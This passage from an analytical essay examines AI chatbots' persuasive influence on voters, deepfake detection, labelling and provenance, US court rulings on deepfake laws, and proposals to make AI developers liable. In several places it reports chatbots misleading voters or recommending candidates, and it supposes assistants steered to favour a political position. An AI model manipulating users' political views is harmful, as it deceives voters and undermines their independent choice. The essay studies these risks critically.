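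They also note that the people and the persuaders in their study were strangers to each other, and that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship, so chatbots might not outdo a voter's friends. But if Barcay is right that companies are competing for affection and trust, some users will come to treat the chatbot as a friend, and a short experiment with strangers could understate its influence.

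*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial that comes closest to testing daily use. The researchers asked participants to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, assigning some to personal topics and some to non-personal ones, and letting the rest talk about anything. Before and after the trial, participants reported whether they would rather discuss personal issues with an AI or a person. Regular use shifted those preferences, even among people who had not chosen to seek emotional support from the chatbot. The trial did not cover politics, but it suggests that people's habits of confiding can change within a month.

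A proper test of Barcay's argument would have to run for months. Researchers could randomly assign people an assistant with or without memory of past conversations, instruct some of the assistants to favour a political position, and measure users' opinions repeatedly. Such a trial would be expensive and raise serious ethical problems, which may explain why there is so little evidence on the most important part of his argument.

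### Whether voters will listen

Felix Simon, a researcher at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism and co-author of the review of the 2024 elections, thinks people greatly exaggerate the danger. In his opinion piece *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, he writes that a world where persuasive AI skews elections "isn't even close". He compares the worry to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, the company that claimed to win votes with personal data in 2016, and says later research has largely debunked such claims.

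Simon has practical doubts about the experiments. Researchers paid the participants to talk with the chatbots, and voters might not bother without payment. He repeats the review's point about scarce attention, and adds that deeply held political beliefs are hard to shift and that people discount information from sources they dislike. He worries more that careless use of AI by governments, politicians and the media will reduce trust in all of them.

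A 2026 campaign in Wisconsin suggests he is right about attention. Two organisations, Defend Our Courts and Convos, built an AI assistant to support Chris Taylor, a candidate for the state's Supreme Court, and texted voters they had identified as undecided. The organisers told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received the texts and just over 10,000 replied, a rate of about 1%. Even if 5% of those who replied had changed their minds, which would have been a remarkable success, the campaign would have gained only about 500 votes.

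Simon's other points are weaker. The likely Trump voters in the Nature experiment presumably had strong views about Harris, and they still moved toward her. As for discounting, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which the researchers told some participants that the chatbot was biased against their party. The warning cut the chatbot's effect by 28%, leaving most of it intact. But the topics were misconceptions about economics, and people may defend their choice of candidate more stubbornly.

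The best reply to Simon is that he is thinking mainly of campaigns that have to interrupt people, while Barcay is thinking of an assistant that people have already chosen to consult. Such an assistant doesn't have to compete for attention, and nobody has to pay its users to take part. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported in October that some voters were using AI to research their ballots and choose candidates. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) found that chatbots sometimes recommended candidates.

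This reply is strong in principle, but so far it applies to few voters, 8% of US adults in the Pew survey. It also depends on someone steering the assistant or on its training tilting the answers. Barcay gives China as an example of a state that uses persuasive technology for propaganda, but he offers no case of an AI company deliberately pushing its users toward a political party.

Campaigns have also started using chatbots to learn about voters. During the midterms, these chatbots could hold thousands of text conversations a day, recording what voters cared about and sometimes trying to change their minds, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democratic candidate who used them, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but said the texts could help voters feel heard. Javaid (2026) reported in *Some are raising ethical concerns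 about political text messages using AI* that companies were training such bots to sound like the candidates.

A campaign that keeps these records could begin its next conversation with a voter already knowing what that person wants. It could also test Barcay's assumption that knowing a person well helps to change that person's mind. It could send personalised replies to some voters and standard ones to others, chosen at random, and so run the test on real voters instead of paid participants.

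## What platforms, AI companies and lawmakers should do

Remedies for fabricated media and AI persuasion can target the media file, the platform that spreads it, or the AI product and the business behind it. When Tristan Harris interviewed Oren Etzioni for the Center for Humane Technology in October 2024, they talked mostly about detectors, watermarks and labels, which target files and platforms. Barcay cares more about the product. He ended his August 2025 essay by insisting that nothing about AI's course is inevitable, because "the business models aren't yet fixed", designs are still in flux, and policy and legal precedent are still taking shape.

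He did not say what the new laws or designs should be. He came closest to a specific demand when he complained that ChatGPT's Memory feature gives users no meaningful choice about what it keeps. The detailed proposals came from his colleagues and their guests.

### How TrueMedia's detector worked

Etzioni's TrueMedia.org checked images, video and audio, but not text or factual claims. Users who uploaded a file or pasted a link to a social media post received an assessment within about a minute.

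Etzioni had tested the existing detectors and found none good enough alone, so TrueMedia combined them. It sent each item to several companies' tools at once, including Reality Defender, Hive and the audio specialist Pindrop. Its own models, six by GeekWire's count, looked for technical traces such as blurry patches and odd patterns of visual noise. The system also analysed transcripts of what people said in videos, and searched the web for earlier versions of images that somebody might have altered. Combining detectors helps much more if they make different mistakes, because one may then catch a fake that another misses.

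Etzioni described a method for catching lip-synced fakes, in which a forger lays new audio over a real video and adjusts the speaker's mouth to match. Hany Farid, a forensics expert at Berkeley, and one of his students thought of running lip-reading software on the video and comparing the result with a transcript of the audio. The altered mouth movements are slightly off, so the two texts differ considerably.

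Etzioni put TrueMedia's accuracy "comfortably above 90%", and admitted that this could still mean ten mistakes in a hundred queries. Harris replied that forgers can reliably make deepfakes but nobody can detect them every time, and that getting closer to perfect detection takes years of research. He wanted society to invest in defences before spreading more tools for making fakes. Forgers do have this advantage, but to change votes they also need an audience, which is much harder to get than a fake.

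Defenders also have to pay for their work. TrueMedia announced in *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025) that it had analysed more than 60,000 items in under a year and would end access to its detector after 13 January. Etzioni said the high cost of running the service contributed to the decision, according to GeekWire's *TrueMedia.org plans to shutter and open source its AI deepfake detector*. The team released its models and code publicly, and Georgetown University took over the project in 2025. Renée DiResta, who discussed the 2024 elections as Harris's guest, now works on it. In late 2026, people still had to request access to a test version.

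### Labels, removal and false alarms

Suppose a platform runs a detector on 1,000 election posts, of which 20 are fake, and the detector is right 90% of the time on both fake and genuine posts. It flags 18 of the 20 fakes, but also 98 of the 980 genuine posts. Only 18 of its 116 flags are correct, or about 16%, because genuine posts far outnumber fakes.

If the platform removed everything the detector flagged, it would take down more than five genuine posts for every fake. Some of those genuine posts would probably be footage that voters ought to see. Harris said platforms would face "rightful attacks" for dismissing real content. Etzioni said he would not remove anything. He preferred a label warning that a named, non-partisan body thought the post looked synthetic or suspicious, and he hoped people would take an extra minute before passing it on.

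A wrong label does less damage than a wrong removal, since people can still see the post and judge it themselves. But 98 genuine posts would now carry official-looking labels that give people a reason to doubt them. AI disclaimers made viewers more distrustful in the political consultants' experiment, and a politician caught on a real recording could cite such a label to dismiss it. Labelling every flagged post automatically could therefore strengthen the liar's dividend.

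The detector would be more useful for choosing which posts people should check. Reviewers would examine 116 posts instead of 1,000, and only two fakes would remain among the 884 they skipped. They could then label the posts they confirmed as fake.

The proportion of fakes matters as much as the detector's accuracy. If a journalist submits 1,000 suspicious clips and half are fake, the same detector flags 450 fakes and 50 genuine clips, so 90% of its flags are correct. On the original 1,000 posts, about a third of the flags would be wrong even if the detector were right 99% of the time. TrueMedia's tool was therefore better suited to fact-checkers than to a platform scanning everything its users post.

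### Watermarks, provenance and the platforms' incentives

Watermarks and provenance records are meant to make this guesswork unnecessary by showing where a file came from and how it has changed. Etzioni thought they were important but "completely impractical" at the time, partly because people can remove watermarks fairly easily. He also thought that even if every AI company added them, they would make no difference unless the viewer's browser or social media app checked for them and displayed the result, because most people won't check for themselves.

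Harris was more hopeful, and in his closing remarks he called for cameras that attach a cryptographic signature to every photograph. He also praised the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of companies working on provenance. The signature lets a photographer prove that an image is genuine without relying on a detector's estimate. But most genuine photographs have no signature, so a missing one doesn't show that an image is fake, and a signature can't show that the scene wasn't staged. Etzioni's point about apps applies here too, since a provenance record is of little use if the platform removes or hides it.

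Etzioni had spoken to the large platforms and said they weren't rushing to check what people post. Harris suggested that the cost of extra computing might be deterring them, but Etzioni thought it was very small for such companies. He saw a bigger obstacle in the clicks and money that the worst material brings in, so he wanted legislation. Barcay's account of social media is similar, and this incentive explains why better detectors alone might change little.

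Etzioni also said that the platforms saw no responsibility to tell the public when AI had manipulated something. The Center for Humane Technology qualified this in a note on the episode page for *Is It AI?* (2024), writing that Meta had publicly committed to flagging such content, while TikTok and Snapchat relied on users to flag it. But Meta's commitment was voluntary, and Etzioni's quiz had shown that users are poor at detecting such content.

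Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators can now fine companies that fail to label AI-generated content appropriately or to disclose certain AI interactions, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The threat of a fine gives companies the incentive that Etzioni found missing, but anonymous forgers are unlikely to comply. The experiment before the 2024 election showed that disclosure does not stop chatbots from persuading people.

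### Deepfake laws in American courts

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical political videos, posted one in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and in September signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

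One California law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, according to Pew Research Center's *Judge strikes down California law restricting AI deepfake content during elections* (2025). Candidates and officials could ask a court to force a platform to comply. Judge John Mendez struck the law down in August 2025. He relied on federal rules for online platforms and declined to decide the free-speech question, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*.

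The other law, AB 2839, targeted people who posted deepfakes and let anyone who received one sue for damages. It covered media that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record and that was likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in the result. Mendez struck it down later that month in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. He agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But because the law singled out speech by its content, the state also had to show that it had chosen the least restrictive way to protect them, and it failed to do so.

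Mendez objected that the law punished deceptive media that could hurt a candidate but not deceptive media that could help one. He also found it too vague, and broader than the law of fraud, which requires that somebody relied on the lie and that it caused actual injury. The law exempted parody that carried a disclaimer, but he thought a compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke". A government that orders a speaker to add a label is compelling speech, which is a problem for people who see labels as the moderate alternative to removal. A platform that adds its own labels doesn't raise the same issue, because the First Amendment restrains the government.

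According to The Washington Times (2025), Mendez accepted that deepfakes "arguably pose significant risks to electoral integrity", but said that governments could not defeat them "through censorship or legislative fiat". Opponents of such laws think the remedy for a false video is more speech. Liberty Justice Center's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026) makes this argument against AB 2655, calling counterspeech a "viable and effective remedy". James Talarico's adverts answering the deepfakes of him suggest that counterspeech can work when the victim has weeks to respond, but it is much less effective against a fake released the night before the vote.

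California appealed, and the two sides were still filing briefs on AB 2655 in March 2026. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled. Other states have fared little better:

- **Hawaii:** A federal judge struck down the state's ban on recklessly distributing deceptive election media in January 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026).
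- **Minnesota:** The state can still enforce its 2023 ban while a lawsuit continues. An appeals court refused to block it because the legislator challenging the law had waited 16 months to ask, Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports. That reason has nothing to do with whether the ban is constitutional.
- **Montana:** In September 2026 a federal judge sided with a political committee accused of breaking a new deepfake law, according to Hansen, in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

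Mendez's reasoning leaves room for a narrower law. A ban on knowingly using a cloned voice to trick people out of voting, as in the New Hampshire robocall, would be easier to defend than a ban on anything likely to damage a candidate's prospects.

### Making AI developers liable

None of these deepfake laws would affect a chatbot that steers a voter with true statements, but the main legislative proposal from the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) might. *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*, which CHT published in 2024, would treat the riskiest AI systems as products and their developers as manufacturers. Casey Mock, then CHT's policy director, presented it on the podcast that September. Barcay ran CHT at the time, but he did not propose a liability rule in his essay.

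Under the framework, a developer owes users reasonable care in design and in warnings. A court would weigh how likely and how serious the harm was when the developer released the product against the burden of a safer design and any loss of usefulness. A plaintiff raising Barcay's complaint about Memory could argue that letting users control what the system stores would add little burden and leave the system almost as useful.

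The framework counts a system as high-risk if people use it, or could foreseeably use it, "to influence elections or voters". That would cover a campaign's chatbot and, if read literally, might also cover any general-purpose model that can draft a leaflet.

Proving harm would be harder. CHT's examples of harm are unlawful acts, discrimination and physical injury, and a voter misled by a chatbot may have suffered none of these. A losing candidate would have to show that the product probably caused the defeat, and nobody has yet shown that for even the most notorious deepfake.

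The preventive half of the framework is therefore more useful for elections. Developers would have to test their systems and publish a data sheet listing intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and test results. The sheet is modelled on the safety sheets for hazardous chemicals. The Commerce Department could sue to enforce these duties. If a developer met them, courts would presume it had acted reasonably, though a plaintiff could try to rebut this. If regulators treated political persuasion as a foreseeable risk, the public might at least learn whether a company had tested for it.

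CHT later backed a federal bill with the same central idea, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley's AI LEAD Act. The bill would class AI systems as products and let people bring federal product-liability claims, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* noted that courts were still unsure whether AI models are products. In Europe, a directive due in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI.

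*The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (Lyons, 2025) argues that ordinary law already governs harmful conduct, and that special penalties for using AI will deter people from adopting it and favour rich companies over start-ups and nonprofits. CHT's proposal partly addresses this objection, since it exempts small businesses that merely use AI and places most of the burden on developers. But small developers get no exemption, and they would find the testing and paperwork harder to afford than OpenAI would. CHT responds more convincingly to the point about existing law, arguing that courts would take years to work out how it applies while companies kept releasing products.

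### Whether machine output is protected speech

AI companies can argue that the First Amendment protects them from this kind of liability because a chatbot's output is speech. Character.AI and Google made this argument when Megan Garcia sued them over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed a long relationship with a chatbot. In May 2025 a Florida judge let the case proceed despite this argument.

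The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) set out its answer in *What Would We Lose If Machines Had Legal "Speech"?*, which followed a July 2025 podcast in which Harris interviewed two lawyers. Larry Lessig, a Harvard law professor, argues that the First Amendment protects human expression, and that a machine which "does not deliberate" should not share that protection. Meetali Jain, Garcia's lead counsel, was more concerned with the companies' claim that listeners have a right to hear the chatbot, which she called "a back door" to complete immunity. Camille Carlton, CHT's policy director, warned of a "snowball of precedent" in which judges apply old rulings to technology that nobody had imagined when those rulings were written. CHT also served as an expert consultant to Garcia's lawyers, so it was not a neutral commentator.

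Lessig's argument is a weak defense of California's deepfake laws. Kohls chose the video's target, jokes and voice, and used AI to carry out those choices, so the video was his own speech. A campaign that instructs a chatbot to praise its candidate can also claim the output as its own speech, but that claim is weaker because nobody at the campaign chose the words.

The argument for listeners' rights is also stronger than Jain allowed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two digital rights groups, urged higher courts to consider users' right to receive information from chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Companies Should Be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*. If a chatbot's answers had no protection at all, a governor's allies could pass a law forbidding it to criticise him. That would harm voters who asked about his record,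 even though the chatbot itself would lose nothing.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this dispute by regulating design instead of messages. A rule that users must be able to see and delete what an assistant stores about them applies regardless of its answers. A ban on chatbots that favour a candidate would depend on the content of their answers and invite the objections that defeated AB 2839. Barcay's emphasis on design therefore has a legal advantage that he did not mention.
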